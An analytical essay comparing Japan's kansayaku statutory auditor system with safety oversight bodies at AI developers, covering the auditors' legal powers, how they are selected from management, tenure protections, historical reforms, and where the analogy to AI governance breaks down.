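# The Japanese kansayaku board as a model for safety oversight inside AI developers, and the problem of choosing overseers from management

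## What is a kansayaku, and why compare it with safety oversight at AI developers?

A kansayaku is an officer of a Japanese company whose task is to check its directors. Shareholders elect kansayaku separately from the directors, and a kansayaku may not also be a director, manager or employee of the same company. English texts translate the title as statutory auditor, company auditor, corporate auditor or Audit & Supervisory Board Member. "Auditor" can mislead, because in large companies an outside accounting firm does most of the financial auditing, and kansayaku mainly examine the directors' conduct.

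The office of kansayaku is Japan's answer to a problem that any large company has. The people who run the business know much more about it than the people who oversee them. They decide what goes into the reports their overseers receive, and they often have a say in who the overseers are. Companies that develop advanced AI have the same problem. Their executives decide whether a powerful model is safe enough to train further or to sell, and the committees, councils and trusts that oversee those decisions depend on the executives for much of what they know. Most of these bodies are only a few years old. Japan has had kansayaku since before the Second World War and has rewritten the rules several times, so there is a long record of what happens when separate officers are responsible for checking a company's leaders.

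### Shareholders, directors and managers

A company's shareholders provide its capital and own it in proportion to their shares. They elect a board of directors, which decides the company's strategy, appoints the chief executive and is accountable to the shareholders for the results. The chief executive and the executives just below form the senior management, who make the daily decisions. Many directors are also executives, and to that extent the board supervises itself.

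Independence means that an overseer has nothing to gain from going easy on the people under review and nothing to fear from being hard on them. Legal tests capture only part of this, because they rely on facts a regulator can verify, such as past employment, family ties and shareholdings. The tests also differ widely between countries. The OECD's *The board of directors*, a chapter comparing company law in 52 jurisdictions, records time limits for independent directors ranging from 3 to 12 years. Most of these jurisdictions also require such directors to be independent of "substantial" shareholders, but the threshold for "substantial" ranges from a 1% holding to 50%.

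IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators, lists five threats to an auditor's independence: self-interest, self-review, advocacy, familiarity and intimidation. The OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Principles of Corporate Governance* (2023) repeats the list. IOSCO had in mind the accounting firms that audit companies from outside, but the list fits other overseers quite well. For example, a finance director who retires and then joins the body that audits the company's management will be reviewing some of their own decisions, and most of the others will have been made by longtime colleagues. Insider selection means filling an oversight post from the management that the post exists to check, and much of the argument about kansayaku concerns this practice.

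Japan's boards of directors were long an extreme case of choosing overseers from management. After the war, companies filled their boards by promoting employees, as the legal scholar Goto describes in *Recent Boardroom Reforms in Japan and the Roles of Outside/Independent Directors*. Some boards had more than thirty members, most of them the chief executive's subordinates. Goto considers it unrealistic to have expected such a board to monitor the chief executive. Someone else would have to do at least some of the monitoring.

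### Three places to put an overseer

In the United States, the overseers are members of the board. Shareholders elect a single board, the board appoints the chief executive, and some of the directors form an audit committee. Stock exchange rules require that committee to have at least three members. They also require a majority of the whole board to be independent, unless the company has a controlling shareholder.

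In Germany, shareholders choose a supervisory board that sits above management. In larger companies, employees help choose it too. No executive sits on the supervisory board, which appoints the management board that runs the company.

Japan's traditional structure has two bodies side by side. Shareholders elect the directors and the kansayaku in separate votes. The directors appoint the chief executive. The kansayaku attend the directors' meetings and may speak, but they have no vote and appoint no one to management. Goto calls this arrangement horizontal, in contrast to the vertical German one. The difference matters because writers sometimes describe both systems as "two-tier".

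Overseers' position in a company affects what they can do. A member of an American audit committee can vote against a proposal, but also shares responsibility for whatever the board decides. A German supervisory board has the strongest power, which is to choose the managers. Kansayaku can neither vote on board decisions nor choose the managers. But they have some distance from the board, because they did not make the decisions they audit, and by law the shareholders, not the board, appoint them.

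Few countries have a system like Japan's. By the OECD's count, 24 of the 52 jurisdictions have single boards, 7 have two-tier boards and 18 allow either. Only Italy, Japan and Portugal have what it calls hybrid systems, in which companies can choose a structure with an additional statutory body mainly for audit. China has moved towards the American arrangement. It revised its company law in 2023 and gave listed companies until January 1, 2026 to replace their supervisory boards with audit committees inside the board of directors. None of this proves that a separate body works badly, but anyone who proposes one for AI developers should know that the arrangement is uncommon.

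### The office in outline

The rules are strictest for public companies that are also large, meaning they have legal capital of at least 500 million yen or liabilities of at least 20 billion yen. Such a company must have a kansayaku board (kansayaku-kai) of three or more members unless it chooses one of the committee structures that Japanese law also permits. At least one member must be full-time, and at least half must be outside kansayaku, who have not worked for the company in the previous ten years and have no close family tie to its directors or key employees. Kansayaku serve four-year terms, compared with two years for directors (Kanda 2024, *Japan's Audit & Supervisory Board Member System*). Kansayaku have wide rights to investigate, and they decide whether the company sues a director.

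Japanese legislators cut back the office of kansayaku in 1950, then strengthened it in 1974, 1981, 1993 and 2001, each time adding to its powers and independence. Four reforms in under thirty years suggest that people who relied on the office kept finding it inadequate, but they also show that Japan thought it worth repairing.

A kansayaku's core job is a legality audit, which checks whether the directors obey the law and the company's articles of incorporation (its founding rules). This is narrower than the word "oversight" implies. Most lawyers hold that the remit excludes an appropriateness audit, which would check whether the directors' decisions are sensible. But directors owe the company a duty of care, and breaching it is unlawful, so Kanda points out that kansayaku must examine business judgements at least far enough to see whether the directors were careless.

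### Why AI developers have a similar problem

An AI developer faces its most important safety decisions about a model at three points. During training, someone has to decide whether to continue as the model becomes more capable. Once the model works, someone has to decide whether to use it internally, for instance to write code or run experiments, before anyone outside has seen it. The last decision is whether to release it to customers or the public. Many developers have published a safety framework, a set of rules on which capabilities require which safeguards before work continues.

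These decisions are often about whether to wait. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) pair two thresholds. If a model's measured capability crosses the first, its safeguards must reach the second, and together these should keep the risk below a level the developer set in advance. However, they observe that few safeguards exist against the gravest risks. A developer can then do little to improve the safeguards in the short run, so it is mainly left to adjust the model's capability, which in practice means holding the model back.

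Holding a model back costs money. The developer has already paid for the computing power, investors expect revenue, and a rival may release first. The executives who make the decision bear those costs most directly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve developers' published frameworks, explicitly connects this problem with corporate oversight. It says that other industries rely on independent challenge to keep commercial pressure from overriding safety, and that most of the twelve developers had documented no equivalent.

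Outsiders cannot easily see how much risk a developer is running. Campos and colleagues found in early 2025 that no developer had publicly stated what level of risk it would accept. Each set the level implicitly through its choice of safeguards, and most third parties could not tell what it was. Governments have the same difficulty. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* examines proposals for the state to license private organisations to certify AI developers. Supporters of these proposals argue that legislators and agencies understand AI systems less well than the laboratories that build them. They may be right, but a developer that picks and pays its own certifier is again choosing its own overseer, and has some influence over how strict that overseer will be.

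A developer's board may know little more about the company's risks than the public does if everything it hears about them comes through management. Schuett (2023), in *AGI labs need an internal audit function*, proposed a remedy from ordinary corporate practice: a team of employees that assesses how well the company manages risk and reports directly to the board, independently of senior management. Among other benefits, this was expected to give the board a more accurate picture of the danger. Two and a half years later, seven of the twelve developers in the 2025 review scored zero for internal audit. Only OpenAI, which has a Safety and Security Committee at board level, and the Korean company Naver scored above 25% for a board committee with explicit responsibility for AI risk. The review graded published frameworks, so a developer may have had arrangements that it did not describe, though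 unpublished arrangements give outsiders little reason for confidence.

Setting up a safety body (any committee, council, trust or officer charged with overseeing such decisions) is not enough either. According to a Lawfare article, Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School holds that a chief executive will remove any internal team unless some power in the company's basic structure prevents it. The article cites OpenAI, where almost half of the safety researchers left after the original board was replaced. People leave companies for many reasons, so the departures alone cannot establish that the structure was at fault. But Tallarita's condition is useful, and it gives a reason to study the kansayaku. A Japanese chief executive cannot dissolve the kansayaku board by reorganising a department, because the office exists by statute. A large public company can drop it only by changing its articles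 of incorporation and adopting another structure that the law recognises.

### Where the analogy breaks down

No published proposal to model AI safety oversight on the kansayaku appears to exist, so the comparison is an analogy. The nearest proposal, inspired by Germany, is in Carter's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which suggests a new class of company under the law of Delaware, where many American companies incorporate. Each would have a management board and a separate technical oversight board, with mandatory checkpoints in the development of its systems. In Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board*, members of the independent board that Meta launched in 2019 offer their own experience as a guide. Borrowing an institution from elsewhere is thus ordinary in this debate, but every borrowed institution reflects assumptions from its place of origin,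 and several of those behind the kansayaku do not fit AI developers.

The most serious difference is whom the overseer protects. Kansayaku owe their duty of care to the company, whereas a safety body is there to protect the public. These interests often coincide, since a disaster would ruin the developer too, but a release may be lawful and profitable while most of its risk falls on people who have no stake in the company. A kansayaku who let it pass might have done nothing wrong. Election by shareholders makes this worse if the shareholders want faster releases. OpenAI and Anthropic have instead limited their investors' power. Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026) reports that Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School criticise them for this, because investors supply the capital without having the last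 word on how management pursues commercial aims. Letting shareholders elect the overseers, as in Japan, would answer that complaint but might well weaken safety.

A kansayaku can check a director's conduct against a statute or the company's articles. Civil aviation has a comparable standard for safety. The American regulator accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, a standard that Campos and colleagues cite to show what AI lacks. Part of a safety body's work does resemble a legality audit. A diligent person with access to the records could determine whether a developer ran the tests that its safety framework requires before release. Whether those tests would have caught the danger is a technical judgement under great uncertainty, closer to the appropriateness audit that kansayaku generally leave alone.

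For the same reason, the Japanese evidence is more useful for some questions than for others. Most of it concerns false accounts and broken laws, where documents exist and investigators can usually establish afterwards what happened. A model's dangerous capability may leave no such record until somebody uses it. The Japanese evidence is therefore of little help in working out whether an overseer can judge a technical risk correctly. It is a better guide to how overseers behave towards the people they oversee, and in particular to whether an overseer will challenge a chief executive they spent their career working for.

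## What can a kansayaku do, and what can it not do?

A kansayaku who suspects a director of breaking the law must first find out what is going on, then try to persuade the board. If that fails, the kansayaku can turn to a court or to the shareholders. The Companies Act provides powers for each stage, most of them in Articles 381 to 388. The government publishes the Act in English on its Japanese Law Translation website.

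### Finding out

Article 381 lets a kansayaku, at any time and without conditions, demand a report from any director, manager or other employee and inspect the company's operations and finances. A kansayaku may question or inspect a subsidiary only when the kansayaku's work requires it, and the subsidiary may refuse if it has justifiable grounds.

Investigations cost money, and the people under investigation usually control the budget. Under Article 388, if a kansayaku hires a lawyer or an engineer and passes on the bill, the company must pay unless it can prove that the expense was unnecessary. This puts a kansayaku in a much stronger position than an overseer who has to ask the chief executive for funds.

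Directors and the accounting auditor must report some problems to the kansayaku without being asked. Under Article 357, a director who learns of anything likely to cause the company serious harm must report it to the kansayaku board immediately. Under Article 397, the accounting auditor, the outside firm that audits the financial statements, must also report any misconduct or serious lawbreaking by directors that it comes across. The directors' duty does not bind employees, so an engineer who knows of a problem can wait until somebody asks. It also covers a danger to the public only if that danger is also likely to cause the company serious harm.

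### Persuading the board

Kansayaku must attend board meetings, and Article 383 requires them to speak when they think it necessary. Article 382 also requires them to report to the board without delay if they find misconduct by a director, a breach of the law or the articles of incorporation, or "grossly improper" facts. A kansayaku who kept quiet to preserve good relations would therefore be neglecting their duties.

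If no board meeting is due, a kansayaku can demand one. The director who convenes meetings then has five days to send out a notice, for a date within two weeks of the demand. If the director does not, the kansayaku can call the meeting directly. The exception is a panel of "special directors", to which boards of six or more, with at least one outside director, may leave decisions on major assets and borrowing. The kansayaku cannot force this panel to meet, and they may send just one of their group to it.

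Two procedural rules give kansayaku more influence than their lack of a vote suggests. Under Article 370, a company whose articles of incorporation allow it can pass a board resolution in writing, without a meeting, if every director agrees. But if a kansayaku objects, the directors have to meet. Under Article 368, the board can skip the notice period for a meeting, normally a week, only if every director and every kansayaku consents. Neither rule lets a kansayaku defeat a proposal, but they make it hard for directors to approve something in a hurry without hearing the objection. This could matter a good deal when the dispute is about timing, as it often is with the release of an AI model.

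If a kansayaku tells a meeting that a proposal is illegal, directors who go along with it will also struggle to claim later that they didn't know. Under Article 369, a director who takes part in a vote is presumed to have agreed with the result unless the minutes record their objection.

### Stopping a director

If the board goes ahead anyway, Article 385 lets a kansayaku demand that a director stop. The director must be breaking the law or the articles of incorporation, acting outside the company's stated purposes, or likely to do so, and the act must be likely to cause the company serious harm. A director can ignore the demand, so the power depends on the courts. A kansayaku can ask a court for a provisional order, which it can issue before a full trial. The court cannot require the kansayaku to put up security for the resulting losses, which few individuals could afford if the order halted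 a large transaction.

Shareholders can also try to stop a director, but they face a harder test under Article 360. They must have held their shares for six months, and in a company with kansayaku they must show that the harm would be irreparable. A kansayaku can therefore act when the expected harm is less severe.

Kansayaku can also go to the shareholders. Under Article 384, they examine whatever the directors intend to put before a shareholders' meeting, and they must report anything illegal or grossly improper to the meeting. Article 314 requires them to answer shareholders' questions, with some exceptions. They can also sue to annul a shareholders' resolution. All this is slow, since the annual meeting may be months away when the board makes its decision.

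### Suing a director

A company that loses money through a director's misconduct can sue for damages. Ordinarily a representative director, who has authority to act for the company, would have to bring the case, perhaps against a close colleague. Article 386 avoids this by having the kansayaku represent the company in any lawsuit between it and a current or former director, and decide whether to bring one.

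Shareholders can put pressure on the kansayaku. Article 847 of the Companies Act, as translated on Japanese Law Translation, allows a shareholder of six months' standing to demand in writing that the company sue a director. The demand goes to the kansayaku, who have sixty days to file the suit. If they do not, the shareholder may bring a derivative action, which is a suit on the company's behalf, so the kansayaku cannot protect a director simply by refusing. Any damages go to the company. A shareholder can sue at once if waiting is likely to cause the company irreparable harm. If the sixty days pass without a suit, the shareholder or the director concerned can ask for the reasons, and the company must give them in writing.

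The Act also keeps down the cost of suing. For court fees, Article 847-4 treats a derivative action as a claim with no monetary value, so a suit for billions of yen costs no more to file than a small one. A shareholder who wins can recover reasonable legal costs from the company, and one who loses owes it damages only if the suit was in bad faith. A defendant who produces initial evidence of bad faith can ask the court to make the shareholder provide security.

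Once a case against a director is under way, any one kansayaku can stop the company from joining the director's side in court or settling with the director, because Articles 849 and 849-2 require every kansayaku to consent. *About Corporate Auditor* (2007), a memorandum by the Japan Audit & Supervisory Board Members Association, explains that all the kansayaku must also agree before the company can discharge a director's liability under the Act's procedures. The discharge is only partial, and the director must have acted in good faith and without gross negligence. Under Article 425, a representative director still owes up to six years' pay, and other executive directors up to four. To forgive the whole sum, the company would need the consent of every shareholder, which is hardly possible in a listed company.

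The shareholder and the director may also settle without the company. The court then notifies the company through the kansayaku, who have two weeks to object in writing. If they do not, the law treats the company as having approved the settlement.

Shareholders can also demand that the company sue a kansayaku. Article 386 covers only cases about directors, so that demand goes to a representative director rather than to the kansayaku. Neither the kansayaku nor the directors decide whether the company should sue one of their own members.

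### The accounting auditor and the audit report

Kansayaku also supervise the accounting auditor. Mitoma, Iwasaki and colleagues (2026) explain in *Corporate Governance 2026* that the kansayaku board, not the directors, has the right to approve the audit firm's appointment, removal and pay, because a firm has a reason to please whoever hires it. In 2007, according to the Japan Audit & Supervisory Board Members Association, the kansayaku board only approved the appointment proposal that went to shareholders. Under Article 344 of the Act, it now decides the proposal's content. It has less control over pay, which the directors still set with its consent. The kansayaku can also dismiss the firm themselves for neglect, misconduct or incapacity, but they must be unanimous and must explain the dismissal at the next shareholders' meeting.

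This arrangement could be useful to AI developers, some of which may choose and pay the organisations that certify them. It lets a company hire its own examiner while taking most of the choice away from the executives whose work is examined.

Every year the kansayaku board issues an audit report on the accounts and the directors' conduct. Shareholders receive it two weeks before their annual meeting. If the kansayaku think that the accounting auditor's methods or results were inappropriate, they must usually give their reasons in the report and then carry out their own audit. The board adopts the report by majority, but Kanda notes that each kansayaku has the right to add a separate opinion. If the accounting auditor disagrees with the kansayaku about whether the accounts comply with the law, Article 398 entitles it to attend the annual meeting and say so.

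### Acting alone

Article 390 allows the kansayaku board to set an audit plan and decide how its members will investigate, but these decisions may not stop an individual kansayaku from using the powers of the office. This is the individual-exercise rule, or *dokunin-sei*. The rule has exceptions, as the Act requires a majority of the kansayaku for some decisions and all of them together for others.

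| Who must agree | Action | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| One kansayaku | Demand reports and inspect the company | 381 |
| One kansayaku | Call a board meeting if the directors fail to | 383 |
| One kansayaku | Block a written board resolution | 370 |
| One kansayaku | Demand that a director stop an unlawful act | 385 |
| One kansayaku | Represent the company in suing a director | 386 |
| A majority | Adopt the audit report and the audit plan | 390, 393 |
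| A majority | Decide which accounting auditor to propose | 344, 393 |
| All | Dismiss the accounting auditor | 340 |
| All | Let the company side or settle with a director whom it could hold liable | 849, 849-2 |
| All | Let the directors propose a partial release from liability | 425 |

A single kansayaku can begin an investigation or a lawsuit, or stop the company from being lenient with a director. This favours the strictest member, since a chief executive who has won over most of the kansayaku can still face an investigation or lawsuit from one who disagrees.

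Uehara (2008), in *監査役会における監査役独任制の矛盾と弊害* ("contradictions and harms of the rule that each kansayaku acts independently"), called for the rule to be abolished. Uehara wrote that the rule lets a few part-time outside kansayaku act independently of a full-time majority from inside the company. But outsiders had come to outnumber insiders, and Uehara thought the rule was now preventing kansayaku boards from acting as one. Part-time outsiders could work only on their specialist subjects and leave the rest to their full-time colleagues, yet the joint audit report would read as though the outsiders answered for matters they had never touched. Uehara used a then-recent scandal at the confectioner Fujiya to develop the argument.

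The complaint about audit reports is fair, but abolishing the rule seems drastic, since a report could state who examined what. Full-time kansayaku also need the rule, not just outsiders, because someone who is at the company every day may discover something that a part-time majority would prefer not to pursue. The newer audit and supervisory committee, which a company can have in place of kansayaku, is closer to what Uehara wanted, because its members must follow the committee's resolutions on how to investigate.

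### What a kansayaku risks by doing nothing

Kansayaku who neglect their duties are liable to the company for the resulting loss under Article 423. Outsiders can claim against them under Article 429 if they acted in bad faith or with gross negligence. The rule is stricter for a false statement on an important matter in an audit report, where the kansayaku must prove that they took due care to avoid liability. Shareholders can reduce what a director or kansayaku owes the company if that person acted in good faith and without gross negligence. For a kansayaku, they can reduce it to about two years' pay. The company can also agree in advance to limit a kansayaku's liability to it.

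*Duties of Statutory Auditor*, by the lawyer Iwaki, summarises a decision by Japan's Supreme Court on July 19, 2021 about how much care a kansayaku must take. An outside accountant was the kansayaku of a small private company from 1967 to 2012, with a remit limited to the accounts. Over ten years from 2007, a bookkeeper embezzled 235 million yen (about $2 million) and forged bank statements to hide it. The kansayaku's associate looked at the forged statements and did not notice the forgery. Because the company's books were false too, the financial statements matched them, and the kansayaku confirmed that they did.

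The trial court held the kansayaku liable for failing to ask for the original bank statements. The Tokyo High Court reversed the ruling, reasoning that a kansayaku with such a limited remit could rely on the books unless they were obviously suspicious. The Supreme Court held instead that a kansayaku may not assume the books are accurate and, where circumstances require, should ask the directors how they prepare the books or check the source documents. It sent the case back to the High Court to decide whether this kansayaku had been negligent.

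The case concerned one small firm's bookkeeping, so it does not settle what a kansayaku at a large company must do. But the Supreme Court, Iwaki reports, relied on the fact that even a kansayaku with a limited remit can demand reports and investigate. Someone with those powers has little excuse for accepting documents without checking them. By the same reasoning, it would be hard to defend a safety overseer at an AI developer who accepted management's summary of a test without asking how the staff had run it.

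### The limits

Under Article 362, the board appoints and removes the representative directors, who would normally include the chief executive, and kansayaku have no vote on the board. A kansayaku who concludes that the chief executive is dishonest can tell the board, the shareholders and a court, but cannot dismiss the chief executive or choose a successor.

The other main limit is that a kansayaku's oversight is restricted to legality. Takahashi and Shimizu, in *The Future of Japanese Corporate Governance*, describe appropriateness as a matter for the board of directors. In practice the restriction is tighter for some powers than for others. Article 381 does not confine investigations to suspected illegality. The duty to report to the board extends to grossly improper facts, and Kanda writes that kansayaku may speak at meetings to prevent "significantly inappropriate" resolutions as well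 as illegal ones. The power to stop a director is narrower. Mere impropriety is not enough, so a kansayaku can investigate and object to much that a court would not stop at their request.

Because carelessness breaches the directors' duty of care, a kansayaku could in principle ask a court to stop a reckless decision as well as a forbidden one. The case would depend on how the directors reached the decision, such as whether they took advice and considered the obvious risks. The court would probably not stop a risky decision that they had studied properly, even if the kansayaku thought it foolish.

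The same argument could apply to an AI developer's safety framework. A framework is not in itself a law and is not normally part of a company's articles, so breaking it would not automatically satisfy Article 385. But directors might well be careless if they released a model without running tests that their own company had called essential.

### One objector out of four

Suppose a machine tool maker plans to ship equipment to a foreign buyer without the legally required export licence. The president wants the board to approve the sale. Three of the company's four kansayaku regard the licence as a formality, but the fourth, Sato, does not.

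Sato first asks the export manager for the file. The kansayaku board's audit plan assigns exports to a colleague, but it cannot prevent Sato from asking. Sato then hires a trade lawyer, who advises that the shipment would be illegal. The company has to pay the lawyer unless it can prove that the advice was unnecessary.

Sato must now report to the board. To avoid a discussion, the president circulates a written resolution. Sato objects, so the directors have to meet. The president suggests meeting the next day, but such short notice requires Sato's consent, and Sato refuses. When the board meets a week later, Sato explains the lawyer's advice. Two of the nine directors change their minds and have their objections recorded in the minutes. The other seven, including the president, approve the sale.

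Sato has no vote, but can still use Article 385. Sato demands that the president cancel the shipment and, when the president refuses, applies to a court for a provisional order. If the lawyer is right, the shipment is clearly illegal. Sato must also persuade the court that the company itself is likely to suffer serious harm, perhaps through fines or the loss of other export business. If the court agrees, it can halt a sale that the board and three of the four kansayaku wanted.

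If the equipment leaves the country before the court rules, Sato can sue the seven directors on the company's behalf for any resulting losses, and the other kansayaku cannot prevent this. If Sato hesitates, a shareholder can demand a suit, which starts the sixty-day period. Whoever sues, the company cannot take the directors' side or settle with them without Sato's consent. The majority may write in the annual audit report that they found no serious breach, but Sato can add a separate opinion for shareholders. The other three would then have reason to worry about their own liability, because they heard the same warning and did nothing. The president stays in office unless the board or the shareholders decide otherwise.

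The outcome would be different if the company had the licence and Sato objected that the buyer would probably never pay. Sato could still ask for the file and warn the board. But if the seven directors had looked carefully at the buyer's finances and decided to take the risk, they would not be breaking the law, and Sato would have no grounds to ask a court to stop them.

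## Who chooses the kansayaku, and why do many come from inside the company?

Few presidents would want a kansayaku like Sato, so it matters how much say a president has in who gets the job. Formally the president has little, because shareholders elect kansayaku and directors in separate votes. In practice management has had a great deal of influence, and the full-time post usually goes to someone who has made a career in the company.

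### How a name reaches the ballot

Shareholders elect the kansayaku by voting on a proposal from the board of directors. The kansayaku board must first consent to the proposal, and it can also ask the directors to put forward a candidate it has chosen. Consent requires a majority of the kansayaku, so a lone objector cannot use the individual-exercise rule to block a proposal. Kanda notes, however, that any kansayaku may give an opinion at the shareholders' meeting on the election of another.

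These rules stop a president from imposing a candidate whom most of the kansayaku oppose, but they leave the search largely to management, so the kansayaku will often be responding to someone else's choice. If the candidate is an employee, the executives know their record and retirement date, and can offer them the job before the kansayaku hear about it. The kansayaku who consent were probably chosen the same way, and may see nothing wrong with it.

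A 2025 survey by the Kansai branch of the Japan Audit & Supervisory Board Members Association covered 250 companies, about 70% of them with kansayaku and nearly all the rest with an audit and supervisory committee. About 41% of respondents learned less than three months before the shareholders' meeting that they were to take the post, and only 12% knew more than six months ahead. One of those 12% received a verbal offer in early 2023 for a post starting in June 2024. The offer came with a one-year extension of the respondent's retirement age as an executive officer to fill the gap, so whoever made it was treating the post as part of the company's ordinary personnel planning.

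In the association's latest annual survey, *第26回年次調査【資料編】監査役(会)設置会社版* (2025), 64% of listed companies with kansayaku had a committee that deals with nominations, or with both nominations and pay. In its commentary on the results, *第26回定時株主総会後の監査役等の体制に関する年次調査 集計結果* (2025), the association warns companies whose committees also consider kansayaku candidates to respect the powers that the kansayaku already have.

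### A predictable vote

For much of the postwar period, a company's president could expect shareholders to elect the proposed kansayaku. Goto describes how the company's banks and friendly business partners, its "stable shareholders", held a large proportion of its shares, often the majority. Each might own only 1%, so none controlled the company. Many of these holdings were mutual, which gave each company a reason not to embarrass the other's management.

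The vote has become less predictable since the 1990s. Banks were in trouble after Japan's asset bubble collapsed, and the government limited how many shares in other companies they could own. Foreign institutions bought much of what the banks sold. These investors are freer to vote against a candidate who seems too close to management, but unless they propose a rival, they can only accept or reject the company's choice.

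Before the law required companies to have any outside kansayaku, many had none. *Auditor Committee Formation and Corporate Governance Mechanisms* (Watanabe and Sakawa, 2010) examined 522 manufacturers in the top section of the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 1991 to 1993 and found that nearly 40% had no outside kansayaku. On average, banks owned 44% of the shares in these companies, compared with 39% in companies that had at least one outsider, and managers owned 2.7%, compared with 1.8%. Watanabe and Sakawa interpret the difference in managers' shareholdings as a sign of entrenchment, meaning that managers who were secure in their jobs avoided outside scrutiny. That may be right, but both differences are small, and ownership explains little of the variation between companies.

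### The usual career path

In the association's 2025 survey, 50.3% of inside kansayaku at listed companies had previously been directors or executive officers, and 42.9% had been department heads. An executive officer here is a senior manager who usually ranks just below the board. Some people fit more than one category.

| Previous position | Inside kansayaku at listed companies, 2025 |
|---|---|
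| President or vice-president | 2.7% |
| Senior managing or managing director | 10.6% |
| Other director | 12.3% |
| Executive officer | 24.6% |
| Head of an audit-related department | 16.6% |
| Head of another department | 26.3% |
| Adviser or contract employee | 3.9% |
| Other | 11.9% |

About 35% of the companies with kansayaku that the association approached took part, and all were members, so the figures may not represent every company. Still, they leave little doubt that many inside kansayaku come from management. Half of those at these companies had belonged to the senior management they now audit, and relatively few had come from an audit department.

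The pattern comes largely from lifetime employment. Large Japanese companies traditionally avoided layoffs, promoted people largely by seniority and kept them until the retirement age, usually sixty. The board of directors was the top rank, and not everyone could reach it. Watanabe and Sakawa, drawing on the economist Masahiko Aoki, describe auditors as senior managers whom the company could not promote to director. That description no longer fits all of them, since about a quarter of the inside kansayaku in the 2025 survey had been directors. For both groups, the office can be a last senior job, and a company can use it to reward long service or to make room for somebody younger.

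Lifetime employment also makes outside candidates hard to find. An employee who has spent thirty years at one company knows in detail how it works, but much of that knowledge would be useless elsewhere. A company that wants an outsider with experience in its industry as a full-time kansayaku would probably have to recruit from its competitors, whose employees have traditionally had good reasons to stay.

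A reasonable argument for choosing insiders is that they are more likely to understand the company's technology. In the 2025 survey, 14% of full-time kansayaku at listed companies had expertise in research, development or technology, compared with 4% of outside kansayaku. The outsiders were mostly accountants, lawyers and people from unrelated companies. They may be very good at auditing legality but miss a problem that any engineer in the company would recognise. This difficulty is worse for AI developers, because many of the people best able to judge a model's dangers work for a developer or did so recently.

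But insiders who know the business may not know how to audit it. In the Kansai branch's survey, where four out of five respondents were full-time insiders, 84% were doing this kind of job for the first time. Among those whose predecessors briefed them, a third got about one day of briefing. One respondent recalled not knowing for some time what a kansayaku had to do. Another, who had been an executive, reported no particular problems, having already seen the company as a whole. A former executive starts with an advantage, but will also be auditing former colleagues and perhaps decisions they made together.

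Some kansayaku also keep ties to management after leaving the job. When the Kansai branch asked what had happened to respondents' predecessors, 57% had left the company, 21% had become advisers or kept a similar connection, and 4% had returned to management. Several of the advisers had stayed to train their successors, which raises little concern. But if executives decide who becomes an adviser, a kansayaku who hopes for such a position has a reason to stay on good terms with them. Researchers have tried to test statistically whether kansayaku with this background are worse overseers.

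### Protection in office

Once in office, a kansayaku has much more job security than a director. The term is four years rather than two, and a company cannot shorten it by changing its articles, according to *The Japanese Independent Director Mechanism Revisited* (Lin 2010). A kansayaku also cannot hold another job in the company or its subsidiaries, so management cannot give a kansayaku a second post and then threaten to take it away.

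Shareholders set the pay of kansayaku separately from that of directors, unless the company's articles already do so. If shareholders approve only a total, the kansayaku divide it among themselves. Almost 98% of listed companies in the 2025 survey paid their kansayaku a fixed monthly salary with no performance element, and fewer than 3% had a stock option scheme for them. The association suggests that companies do not see the work as directly linked to business results. Fixed pay makes sense for overseers because it gives them little to gain personally from a decision that raises both profits and risk. An overseer who owned a lot of an AI developer's stock could gain much more from such a decision.

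Shareholders need two-thirds of the votes at a meeting to remove a kansayaku before the end of a term, but normally only a simple majority to remove a director. Mitoma and colleagues add that a kansayaku dismissed without justifiable grounds can claim damages. One who resigns may attend the next shareholders' meeting and give a view of what happened, and the other kansayaku may speak about it too, so a president who forces a kansayaku out risks having the matter raised in public.

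Companies seldom test these protections. None of the 856 listed companies in the 2025 survey reported dismissing a kansayaku, but 121 reported that one had resigned before the term ended. At 19 of these companies, the reasons included a change of duties, such as a return to management. At 17, they included internal rules, such as a retirement age for people of a certain rank. The association finds resignations under internal rules rather worrying because the law fixes the term. The largest group, 78 companies, cited other personal reasons, and the association doubts that all of these resignations were voluntary.

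Three-quarters of the 121 companies told shareholders nothing about the reasons, either in the annual business report or at the meeting. The two-thirds rule protects a kansayaku who wants to stay, but not one who agrees to leave quietly, and the right to speak is weak if the person leaving would rather not use it. A kansayaku moving to another job in the same corporate group has an obvious motive to stay silent.

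### Repeated reforms

For half a century, Japanese legislators have tried to make kansayaku more independent. They have lengthened the term, increased the number of kansayaku and required more of them to be outsiders, but they have never barred companies from filling the remaining seats with their own managers.

| Reform | Term | Minimum number in large companies | Outsiders required | Who counted as an outsider |
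|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1974 | 1 year | 1 | None | No rule |
| 1974 | 2 years | 1 | None | No rule |
| 1981 | 2 years | 2, including one full-time | None | No rule |
| 1993 | 3 years | 3, including one full-time | 1 | No job at the company or a subsidiary in the past 5 years |
| 2001 | 4 years | 3, including one full-time | Half | No job at the company or a subsidiary at any time |
| 2014 | 4 years | 3, including one full-time | Half | No such job in the past 10 years, and no disqualifying tie to a parent company or the directors' families |

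Kansayaku lost the power to audit directors' conduct in 1950, leaving them only the accounts. The 1974 reform restored that power and doubled their term to two years. The 1981 reform required large companies to have a full-time kansayaku and separated the pay of kansayaku from that of directors. The full-time requirement was meant to strengthen the office, and probably did, but it also created the post that insiders have found easiest to fill. An accountant or lawyer with other clients can attend a monthly meeting, but is much less likely to give up a practice to work at one company every day.

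Scandals in banking and the securities industry led to the 1993 reform, which created the kansayaku board and required at least one outsider. While the reform was in preparation, Ibayashi argued in *監査役制度の改正について* ("on the reform of the kansayaku system") that the office had achieved little in practice and that foreigners found it hard to understand, and suggested abolishing it as one solution. Legislators strengthened it instead, but set an easy test for outsiders. A former director could qualify five years after leaving, and might then audit people he or she had trained and promoted.

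The 2001 reform was much stricter. It raised the required share of outsiders to half and stopped counting anyone who had ever worked for the company as an outsider. It also gave kansayaku the right to consent to candidates, so that the directors could no longer choose them alone. As a concession to business, the reform capped the damages that directors and kansayaku might have to pay. Lin writes that most observers regard the cap as an attempt to calm companies angry about the growing number of shareholder lawsuits.

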